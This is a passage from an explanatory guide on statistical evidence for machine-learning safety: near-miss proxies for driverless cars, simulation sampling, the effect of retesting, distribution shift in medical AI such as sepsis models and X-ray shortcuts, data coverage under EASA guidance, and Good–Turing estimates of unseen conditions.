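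Crashes are rare, but hard braking and near misses are common, so assessors could count those and use them to estimate the crash rate. In the American figures that Kalra and Paddock used, there are about 71 reported injuries for every death. If driverless cars had the same ratio, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be as informative about deaths as 275 million miles without a death.

The conversion is accurate only if the ratio, which comes from human drivers, also holds for the system being tested. A car that avoided most minor collisions but sometimes failed to see a pedestrian at night could have a low injury count and many deaths. Waymo's uneven improvement across crash types suggests that the ratio may well differ for machines. Checking the ratio for a particular system would require counting enough of the rare crashes, which is what using near-misses was supposed to avoid.

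Developers can also change the number of near-misses recorded without changing the danger. For example, a car that brakes more gently will record fewer hard stops even if it is no safer. Zhao and colleagues similarly reject safety claims based on the trend in disengagements (when a human driver takes over from the system), although they consider the trend useful for planning. Near-misses are much better as warnings than as measures of safety, because a sudden rise deserves investigation even if nobody knows how many crashes it implies.

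### Searching for failures in simulation

Driving at random, in a simulator or on a road, wastes most of the test on easy miles. Importance sampling concentrates on dangerous scenarios and then corrects for having made them too common:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ failᵢ × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

Here failᵢ is 1 if the system fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't, f is the scenario's probability on real roads, and g is its probability in the simulator. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. Engineers simulate this 10,000 times, and the car hits the child 10 times, or 0.1%. The scenario then adds one collision per 100 million miles to the estimate. A car would have to drive a billion miles on real roads to meet this situation 10,000 times. A related technique, the cross-entropy method, runs the simulation in rounds and shifts each round towards the scenarios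 that caused failures in the one before.

This saves a great deal of driving, but the result depends on three things that simulated miles can't check. If the child runs out ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true rate is ten times their estimate. The simulated child and camera images must also be realistic enough for the car to react as it would on the road. Finally, the estimate leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but thought the main doubt was now about the test software, including the part that decides whether an answer is right.

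A search without these corrections can find failures but can't measure how often they happen. For example, the attack on KataGo proved that a weakness existed, but not that an ordinary opponent would find it. Such a search is still useful to developers, who can fix the failures it finds, and to a regulator deciding whether a design is fundamentally unsound.

### Testing the same system twice

All these calculations assume that the developers test one fixed version of the tool once. Suppose they study the 10 cancers it missed, retrain it until it catches them, and repeat the test on the same 200. The tool now misses none, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5%, but that limit is meaningless because the developers have used the test scans to tune the tool.

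The problem remains even with new cases for each test if developers can keep trying. A tool whose true miss rate is exactly 8% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a test based on the exact interval. If its developers make ten changes that don't affect the miss rate and test the tool on new cases after each, the chance of passing at least once rises to as much as 22%. A hospital should therefore ask how many tests the company has run, including the ones it failed.

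In practice, reusing a test set can do less damage than these examples suggest. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years to compare systems. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the systems that had done best on the old images generally still did best on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the falls mainly to the new images being slightly harder, not to years of reuse. However, the original test sets had 10,000 and 50,000 images, and few researchers would have retrained a system on the particular images it got wrong. In a test set with only 200 cancers, a few targeted fixes can change the result substantially.

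Changing the system weakens earlier evidence, even if the test was fair. As Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse that fault could be. The cautious response is to start counting again after each change. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death but changes its software ten times at equal intervals, the latest of its eleven versions has driven only 25 million miles. By the rule of three, its death rate could still be as high as 12 per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate.

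Discarding all the earlier miles seems excessive when the change is small. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence an assessor can keep. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has the same 90% prior confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the old version and only partly carries over to the new one.

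## Will a test result hold in a new place?

The scan-triage tool achieved 95% sensitivity across three hospitals, and the fourth needs to know what will change when it uses the tool. Medical systems have often performed worse in new places, sometimes much worse. Some recent ones have done well, but mostly after their users retrained them on local records.

### Three ways conditions can differ

Let x be a scan and y the true diagnosis. Statisticians sort distribution shifts by which probabilities change:

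| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of scans | p(y given x), the chance of cancer for a particular scan | More scans of elderly patients |
| Prevalence shift (or label shift) | p(y), how common cancer is | p(x given y), what cancerous and healthy scans look like | 1% of scans show cancer, not 10% |
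| Concept shift | p(y given x) | Possibly p(x) | Doctors count some early growths as cancer that the other hospitals recorded as healthy |

The remedy depends on the type of shift. For a covariate shift, assessors can give more weight to the old test scans that resemble the new patients' scans, provided the old test included enough of them. They can correct for a prevalence shift with arithmetic alone. To detect a concept shift, somebody has to establish the true diagnosis for new cases, because the scans may look the same as before. Most moves to a new place involve more than one type of shift. For example, a hospital may have fewer cancers because it scans people without symptoms, and their tumours will tend to be smaller and harder to see.

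### The same tool with far more false alarms

The fourth hospital already knows about one prevalence shift. Its radiologists will want to know what share of flagged scans really show cancer, which is called the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With sensitivity fixed at 95% and specificity at 90%, 10,000 scans give these results:

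| Prevalence | Cancers flagged | False alarms | PPV | Cancers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 900 | 51% | 50 |
| 1% | 95 | 990 | 9% | 5 |

At the original hospitals, about 51% of the scans the tool flagged were cancers. At the fourth hospital, about 9% will be, although the tool works exactly as before. If a company advertises the 51%, that figure depends as much on the test hospitals as on the tool. Sensitivity and specificity are more reliable guides to how the tool will perform at another hospital, but only if the cancers and the healthy scans look much the same in both places.

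### How well have medical systems travelled?

Many studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system has an AUC of 1. A change in how common the disease is doesn't by itself affect the AUC, so a lower AUC in a new place points to some other difference.

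The best-known failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by 2021. That year, Andrew Wong and colleagues published what they described as its first independent validation, covering about 38,500 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, they found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic, the model's developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

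Part of that gap comes from a different definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, a method he considered imprecise. The model's performance also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for its AUC in external tests, so in at least one of them it did worse than guessing. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

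In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can fine-tune (train further) on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
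| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites, where the old one had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version's results are close to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But no single alert threshold would suit all four health systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. The study can't show how the model performs without fine-tuning. It also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

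In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They then ran it on 198,494 later visits without showing staff its predictions. The AUC was 0.88 in the academic hospitals, 0.90 in the community hospitals and 0.89 in two much smaller ones, so one locally trained model performed similarly in quite different hospitals.

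These high AUCs partly reflect which patients the researchers counted. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and most were probably easy to tell apart from the seriously ill. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. The same effect may explain some of the variation between the four health systems, since the typical visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth but about a day at the other two. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 to 0.94 under three standard definitions. Two hospitals can therefore get different AUCs from a model that works equally well for similar patients in both.

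Sepsis Watch, from Duke University, is a more encouraging case. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. The test covered 205,005 visits to four emergency departments, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, describes Sepsis Watch's performance across health systems as strong, but says such results are still uncommon.

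Systems that read medical images have had similar difficulties. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, and tested them on new X-rays from these two and from Indiana. These are the AUCs:

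| Trained on X-rays from | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at one hospital performed significantly worse at the other. Their performance also dropped on the Indiana data, but not by a statistically significant amount. Those data included only 39 X-rays showing pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

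### Learned shortcuts

The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, much higher than at either hospital alone. It had probably learned to recognise the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a program that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture without looking for signs of pneumonia. A separate network they trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources.

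To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was in each source. When it was equally common in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When it was about ten times as common in one source, the network's score on its own test set rose, but it did significantly worse in Indiana than on that test set.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists several, including the pen marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles and the drains they insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on drains finds patients whose collapsed lung has already been diagnosed. In experiments on two large collections of X-rays, performance fell when the researchers left out the images with drains.

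This problem was especially severe in early Covid detectors, because their developers often took X-rays of infected and uninfected people from separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system using 408 Covid X-rays from scientific publications and websites. The other X-rays came from NIH. The system lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, and simpler networks did no better.

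DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to see what the system was basing its predictions on. Radiographers put a small letter on an X-ray to mark left or right, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a Covid X-ray and a healthy one changed the system's predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also made the system more likely to predict Covid.

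An external test doesn't catch every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets, so a system that relied on either could do well at a new hospital if the same pattern held there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should also examine which parts of an image drive the predictions. But the maps they used for this sometimes highlighted the lungs as well as the markers, so a reassuring map is weak evidence that a system uses no shortcuts, and editing the images is a more direct test.

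### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even networks with no obvious shortcut can behave unpredictably in a new place. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different systems that score equally well on the usual test set. Suppose the developers of the scan-triage tool train it twice on the same scans, changing only the random starting values of its parameters. One copy might rely mainly on a tumour's outline and the other on its texture. Both could catch 95% of cancers at the original hospitals, but if the fourth hospital's scanner blurs fine texture, only the first copy will still work well there.

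Underspecification is a different problem from pen marks on moles. If the marks help to predict the label in the training data, the network with the best test score will use them, and retraining will produce the same fault. An underspecified training process may produce a network that works well in a new place, but the test score can't distinguish it from the others.

D'Amour and colleagues found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They used stress tests, which examine a system under chosen conditions. One kind compares results between groups of patients, another uses data from a changed source, such as a new camera, and a third alters individual cases to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Networks that differed only in their random starting point scored nearly the same on ordinary tests but clearly differently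 on stress tests.

A hospital should therefore test the exact version it will use. A good local result for one version is weaker evidence about a retrained version than it seems, even if the training scans and the standard test score haven't changed.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some researchers have tried to predict accuracy in a new place without establishing any true answers there. The idea grew out of work by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, whose new ImageNet test set lowered the networks' accuracy by very regular amounts:

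new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A network that scored 80% on the old images could be expected to score about 69% on the new ones. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found similar lines for many other shifts, after rescaling the scores, and called the pattern "accuracy on the line". These findings are compatible with D'Amour's results, though they seem to contradict them. Recht's networks had old scores ranging from about 21% to 83%, so a strong overall trend is easy to see. D'Amour's networks all had nearly the same score, and the differences between them appear as scatter around such a line.

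Drawing the line still requires labels from the new place. In 2022 Christina Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without them. They measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed with each other, first on the old data and then on the new. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement usually followed nearly the same one. The fourth hospital could therefore ask for several versions of the tool, measure how often they agree on the original hospitals' scans and on its own, and use the resulting line to estimate the tool's new accuracy from its old accuracy.

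The method fails when accuracy doesn't follow a line, and the hospital can't be certain whether it does without labels. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals and one of their closest data sets to the scan-triage problem. Networks that share a shortcut can also agree on wrong answers.

For this hospital, an estimate of overall accuracy would be nearly useless anyway, because a 10-point fall in sensitivity would barely change it. The share of scans that the tool flags would fall only from 10.85% to 10.75%. Counting flags is still an easy way to check for false alarms. If the tool flagged 20% of local scans, the hospital would know that something had changed before anybody made a diagnosis.

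### Making a few labels go further

If the hospital has some labelled scans, the simplest use for them is as a local test set. The hospital doesn't have to know which kind of shift has occurred. But a small test set leaves a lot of uncertainty, since missing one of 20 local cancers would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 25%.

Recalibration adjusts a system's scores to local conditions. A score of 20% is well calibrated if 20% of patients who receive it have the disease. When only the prevalence differs, going from π₀ to π₁, the correction is

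new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Moving from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11, so a scan with an even chance of showing cancer at the original hospitals has about an 8% chance at the fourth. This recalibration doesn't change how the tool ranks the scans, so it can't help a tool that confuses cancers with healthy tissue. The hospital could also lower the score at which the tool flags a scan, which would catch more cancers and cause more false alarms. But it would need a fair number of local cancers to choose the new threshold, and it couldn't then use those scans to test the tool.

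Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few human labels with many predictions from a model. It takes the model's average prediction over N unlabelled cases and corrects it by the model's average error on n labelled ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Suppose the hospital wants to check its cancer rate, and a language model reads the follow-up records of 20,000 patients and reports cancer in 1.3% of them. Doctors check another 1,000 records, chosen at random. The model reports 13 cancers in these records, but there are really 10. It missed one and wrongly reported four. That is 3 too many per 1,000, or 0.3%, so the corrected estimate is 1.3% − 0.3% = 1.0%. This estimate is about as precise as if the doctors had checked 1,750 records without the model.

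The correction makes the estimate fair even if the model is poor, but a poor model adds little precision. The doctors must also choose their records at random from the same hospital. The method helps much less with very rare events. If the tool misses 5% of cancers, only about 5 scans in 10,000 contain a missed cancer, so the doctors' 1,000 records would include half a missed cancer on average. The correction would depend on whether they happened to pick a record with one.

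### A test plan for the fourth hospital

Suppose the hospital takes 20,000 scans a year, of which about 200 show cancer. Collecting new cases would take this long:

| Cases | Purpose | Scans needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cancers | Notice a very large fall in sensitivity | 5,000 | 3 months |
| 400 cancers | Meet the 8% target if the tool misses at most 21 | 40,000 | 2 years |
| 580 cancers | Meet the 8% target if the tool misses at most 33 | 58,000 | 2.9 years |
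| 36 of the unusual cancer | Show a miss rate of at most 8% for that cancer if the tool misses none | 360,000 | 18 years |

With 400 cancers, a good tool would fail too often by chance, so the hospital should aim for 580. It would also have to wait about another year for cancers that everybody missed to be found. After four years, the company would probably have replaced the tool.

The hospital can save most of this time by using its archive. Three years of old scans should contain the 580 cancers, and the tool can process those scans in days or weeks. The scans should be at least a year old, so that most missed cancers have since appeared in the patients' records. Before the test, the hospital should settle the version of the tool, the threshold, the definition of cancer and the number of misses it will accept.

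It should then check for cancer in the same way whether or not the tool flagged a scan, preferably by matching every patient to a cancer registry. Otherwise the tool's sensitivity would look much too high. The sepsis studies have a related weakness. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so their figures leave out sepsis that nobody suspected.

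Old scans may also differ from current ones. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a Covid detector on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it was developed from and 0.67 on the other, which ended almost a year later. If the fourth hospital replaced its scanner last year, the archive result should carry much less weight, and the hospital might do better to borrow cases from hospitals with the same new scanner.

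While the archive test is under way, the staff can cover labels and markers on a few hundred scans and run the tool again. Its flags should hardly change. They can also compare its sensitivity for small and large tumours, and for each scanner, although some of these groups will have too few cases for firm conclusions.

If the tool passes, the hospital should run it silently on new scans for three months. Dutta and colleagues did the same with the sepsis model, for longer. Three months of scans would include about 50 cancers, too few to confirm the 8% target, since two misses would fit a true miss rate from 0.5% to 13.7%. The silent run can still show whether the tool receives images correctly from the current scanners and flags about 11% of scans, as expected.

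If the tool misses 34 or more of the 580 cancers, the hospital should not use it on the basis of that test, even though one good tool in five would fail by chance. A local test is not realistic for the unusual cancer, so the hospital would have to pool cases with many other hospitals or tell its radiologists that nobody knows how well the tool detects that cancer.

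## Do the data cover the conditions of use?

A test on local scans covers only the conditions that occur in them. For example, the fourth hospital's archive may contain no scans from the newest scanner of patients with a metal hip, so a good overall result would not show how the tool handles them. Data are complete if they contain every relevant condition, and representative if they contain the conditions in the same proportions as in use. Assessors can check both properties reasonably well for listed conditions. For unlisted conditions, a method from wartime codebreaking can estimate how much is missing but cannot identify what is missing.

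### From the ODD to a list of parameters

The scan-triage tool's operational design domain (ODD) might begin as a phrase, such as "adult body scans from modern scanners", which is too vague to check data against. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* describes how to make an ODD precise. Applicants start with the conditions in which the whole system must work and derive parameters for the learning component. They can add parameters for the sensor's output, such as image contrast or the blur caused by a vibrating camera. The range of one parameter may depend on another. The component's range can be narrower than the whole system's, for instance by excluding bad weather, or in exceptional cases wider, if the extra data improve performance. Specialists then review the list of parameters, and the data must meet requirements based on it, including completeness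 and representativeness.

The tool's developers might end up with eight parameters: age, body size, scanner model, radiation dose, image sharpness, contrast dye, implants and the reason for the scan. They have to divide continuous quantities such as age into levels before they can count combinations, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes. Deciding where to divide them takes judgement. For example, a band for everyone over 70 could contain hundreds of patients but none over 90.

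Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A representative set of 20,000 scans from the fourth hospital would contain about 2 cases of the unusual cancer, but a useful test needs at least 36. Developers can collect extra rare cases and then correct for the surplus, as in importance sampling.

### Counting combinations

With five levels for each of the eight parameters, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible combinations, or cells. Even if 100,000 scans all fell into different cells, 74% of the cells would be empty. If every cell were equally likely, chance repeats would raise this to about 77%, and the real figure would be higher still because scans cluster in common conditions. The tool's 20,000 training scans leave at least 95% of the cells empty. Adding a ninth five-level parameter would describe the conditions in more detail, but it would also multiply the number of cells by five, so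 the same scans would cover a smaller share of them.

An empty cell doesn't necessarily mean poor performance. A network that has learned from elderly patients and from low-dose scans may well cope with a low-dose scan of an elderly patient. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, therefore asks only that the data contain every combination of a few parameters at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations of a given size that appear in the data. "Valid" matters because some combinations are impossible, and nobody needs data for those. If all are possible here, the numbers are:

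| Parameters combined | Combinations to cover | Combinations in one scan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 28 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 56 |
| 4 | 43,750 | 70 |
| All 8 | 390,625 | 1 |

The 700 pairings come from 28 pairs of parameters, each with 25 pairings of levels. One scan contains 28 pairings, so covering all 700 takes at least 25 scans. A well-chosen set of 49 scans is enough.

Pairwise coverage misses failures that occur only when three conditions are present together, such as a very large patient, a low dose and an old scanner. Those 49 scans would leave out at least 61% of the three-way combinations. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. These studies support testing combinations of more than two conditions, but they are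 weak evidence that such tests would find most failures in a neural network, whose output can depend on thousands of pixels together.

A pairing also counts as covered after a single scan, which gives almost no information about the miss rate. To show that the tool misses at most 8% of cancers in every pairing, it would have to catch all 36 cancers tested in each. That would take at least 900 cancers, even if they were spread evenly across the pairings.

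A more practical use is to compare two data sets. *Systematic Training and Testing* describes how to measure the share of combinations in one set that are absent from another. If the fourth hospital's archive contains 600 of the 700 pairings and the training scans lack 30 of those 600, the share is 5%. The hospital can calculate this without any diagnoses and gets a list of 30 pairings to examine first.

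### The checks EASA suggests

In Objective DM-07 of its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to verify their data and suggests several methods, including counting the examples in each cell, as above.

Another is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Empty areas in a plot of the data along the first two or three directions may indicate missing conditions. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly. Even coverage suits completeness, but a representative data set should be denser where conditions are common, so an uneven plot isn't always a fault. The plot also can't show anything about a condition that never varies, such as radiation dose if every scan used the same one.

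Goodness-of-fit tests compare the proportions in the data with those expected in use. Suppose 40% of the fourth hospital's patients are over 70, but only 700 of the 2,000 original test scans (35%) show patients of that age. The chi-squared test adds up the squared differences between actual and expected numbers, each divided by the expected number:

(700 − 800)² / 800 + (1,300 − 1,200)² / 1,200 ≈ 20.8

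Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test set has too few older patients. With the same percentages in a set of 100 scans, the result would be about 1.0 and the data would pass, so a pass may only mean that the sample is small. The test also requires knowing the true proportions, and EASA considers getting reliable information about them one of the major difficulties.

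Checking each parameter separately can also miss problems in how the parameters combine. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report on a joint project by EASA and Daedalean, recounts a piece of machine-learning folklore about a tank detector that relied on the time of day. Even if its pictures had covered every hour and included plenty of tanks, they could have misled the network if most of the tank pictures came from the same part of the day. Checking time of day and the presence of tanks together would have exposed this. More generally, a summary of the data can show that their distribution is wrong, but can't prove that it is right.

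A discriminator is a program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from inside the domain. EASA requires this probability to be high for data from inside the domain and low for data from outside it. A discriminator needs no diagnoses, and it can pick up differences in texture or background that no list of parameters would describe. Its weakness is that developers choose the outside examples used to check it, so a discriminator that rejects holiday photographs may still accept scans from a badly adjusted scanner.

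EASA advises applicants to set requirements before they choose a technique, because it is easy to find a reassuring plot afterwards. It also says they must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually a great deal of expert judgement. This conclusion comes from the MLEAP Consortium, which identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and tried out methods on tables, images and speech. None could isolate even some of those factors, and the tests on speech gave no useful results. The consortium found the methods helpful for organising an assessment, but concluded that they all "remain fuzzy" and need rigorous expert analysis. A hospital can therefore ask which conditions the experts considered, which gaps they accepted and why, but it can't ask for a completeness score to compare with a limit.

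### The traffic cone

Experts can only judge the conditions they think of. During the EASA–Daedalean project, which ended in 2021, a network for spotting aircraft in camera images misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter. This was probably because its training images included the R66, a helicopter whose rotor stands on a part with a similar triangular shape.

A list of conditions for spotting aircraft would include weather, distance and type of aircraft, but hardly anyone would add traffic cones. The grid would then have no cell for cones, and no goodness-of-fit test would check how common they were. If the data contained no cones, a PCA plot would show no gap where they belonged, and a discriminator would have no picture of a cone to assess. The tank detector's fault was easier to find because it involved two conditions anybody could have listed.

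Cima and colleagues suggest using the trained network to look for such mistakes. Developers can cover parts of an image and see when the network's confidence falls, or generate images that make it as confident as possible. If an image generated for "helicopter" consisted mainly of triangles, developers would have a reason to test the network on other triangular objects. Some popular methods for showing what a network relies on give much the same picture whatever the network has learned, so developers should first check that a method gives different pictures for a trained and an untrained network.

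### Estimating what has not turned up yet

Searching can uncover unlisted conditions one at a time, but it doesn't show how many remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while trying to break the German Enigma cipher. Their estimate uses the types of event that have occurred exactly once:

share of future events that belong to unseen types ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of events in the log and f₁ is the number of types with a single event. Suppose the fourth hospital logs the 5,000 scans of its three-month silent run, and staff sort them into types by distinctive features, such as an implant or an odd position. If 40 scans are each the only one of their type, the estimate is 40/5,000, or 0.8%. About 160 of the hospital's 20,000 scans a year would then be of types missing from the log.

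This works because each of the 5,000 scans in the log can serve as a test of whether a scan is of a new type. A scan's type counts as new if no other scan in the log shares it. This is true of exactly 40 scans, or 0.8%.

The great advantage over a grid is that nobody has to list the types beforehand. Someone who had never thought of traffic cones could still record one when it appeared. But staff have to notice what is unusual about a scan. If they file an unusual scan under an existing type, the estimate will be too low.

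Like a test score, the estimate assumes that events are independent and come from an unchanging source. If every patient had two scans, each rare type would appear at least twice and the estimate would fall to zero, even though the log would cover no more conditions than before.

The result also depends heavily on how finely staff divide the types. If they treated every scan as unique, the estimate would be 100%. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the idea to types with too few examples, setting the minimum at five. In recordings from wearable movement sensors, they observed 14 types when they counted only activities, and 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With even finer types, they reported that about 95% of use fell below the minimum. They reported the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, but so few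 admissions would leave most diagnoses with fewer than five cases anyway. Neither figure is a true Good–Turing estimate, because both come from observed frequencies, which give unseen types a probability of zero.

Even with well-chosen types, the estimate is uncertain. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery with AI, describes guaranteed error limits on the order of 1/√n, or about 1.4 percentage points for 5,000 scans. This limit is larger than the estimate itself, but the typical error in this example is much smaller, between 0.1 and 0.2 points. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), results of this kind apply to the unseen types in total and give no probability for any particular one.

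### Unknown hazardous scenarios

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with the same problem. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm caused when a system isn't good enough for a situation, even though no part has broken. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to minimise the unknown hazardous ones. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must also show that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets their acceptance criteria, and monitor vehicles in use to check their estimate of that risk.

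Good–Turing estimation can help with this if developers count only hazardous types. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version for items of special interest. If the tool failed dangerously on 3 of the 40 one-off types, the estimate for unseen hazardous types would be 3/5,000 (0.06%), or about 12 scans a year. With only 3 events, the true figure could easily be twice as high. Developers also have to decide what counts as hazardous. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) found that ISO 21448 doesn't define "hazardous behavior", although some of its central terms depend on it.

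How much more logging would help depends on how the unseen share is divided. Both of these cases fit the hospital's estimate of 0.8%:

| Number of unseen types | Frequency of each | Unseen share after another 20,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% |
| 8,000 | 1 in a million | 0.78% |

A year of logging would find most of the types in the first case but hardly any in the second. The number of these rare types already logged exactly twice can help tell the cases apart, because it should be about 10 in the first and probably zero in the second. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are a great many very rare triggers, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios for high confidence may be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence about known hazards is favourable.

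### Filling gaps with synthetic data

Developers can sometimes create examples of conditions they know are missing from their data. EASA accepts filling such gaps with altered copies of real data or with synthetic data from models or virtual sensors. The MLEAP Consortium suggests adding generated cases to a test set, using the operational design domain (ODD) to decide which cases to generate.

Altering real data to imitate other conditions is most convincing when the alteration degrades the data. Developers can imitate a low-dose scan by adding noise to a full-dose one, because the full-dose scan contains more information than the imitation needs. Imitating better data is much harder. Cima and colleagues point out that a dark image may contain less information after brightening than one taken at the right brightness. Even simple alterations can be unrealistic. EASA gives flipping as an example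 of an alteration, but a mirrored chest scan shows the heart on the wrong side.

Simulated scenes can also fill cells that would be dangerous or very slow to fill with real data, such as a child running into the road in heavy snow. Developers can check directly whether simulated data are realistic enough only in conditions for which they also have real data. Comparing individual cases is a much stronger check than comparing averages. Suppose 200 cancer patients have had a full-dose scan and a low-dose scan within a few days of each other. The developers add noise to the full-dose scans to simulate low-dose ones, then run the tool on both the real and the simulated low-dose scans. If the tool misses 12 cancers in each set but only 2 of them are the same, the simulation probably obscures cancers differently from a real low-dose scan, and the totals may not match at an even lower dose.

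They can also train a second program to tell real scans from simulated ones. If it can, they should find out what difference it uses and whether that difference affects the tool. A better program might still find a difference if this one doesn't.

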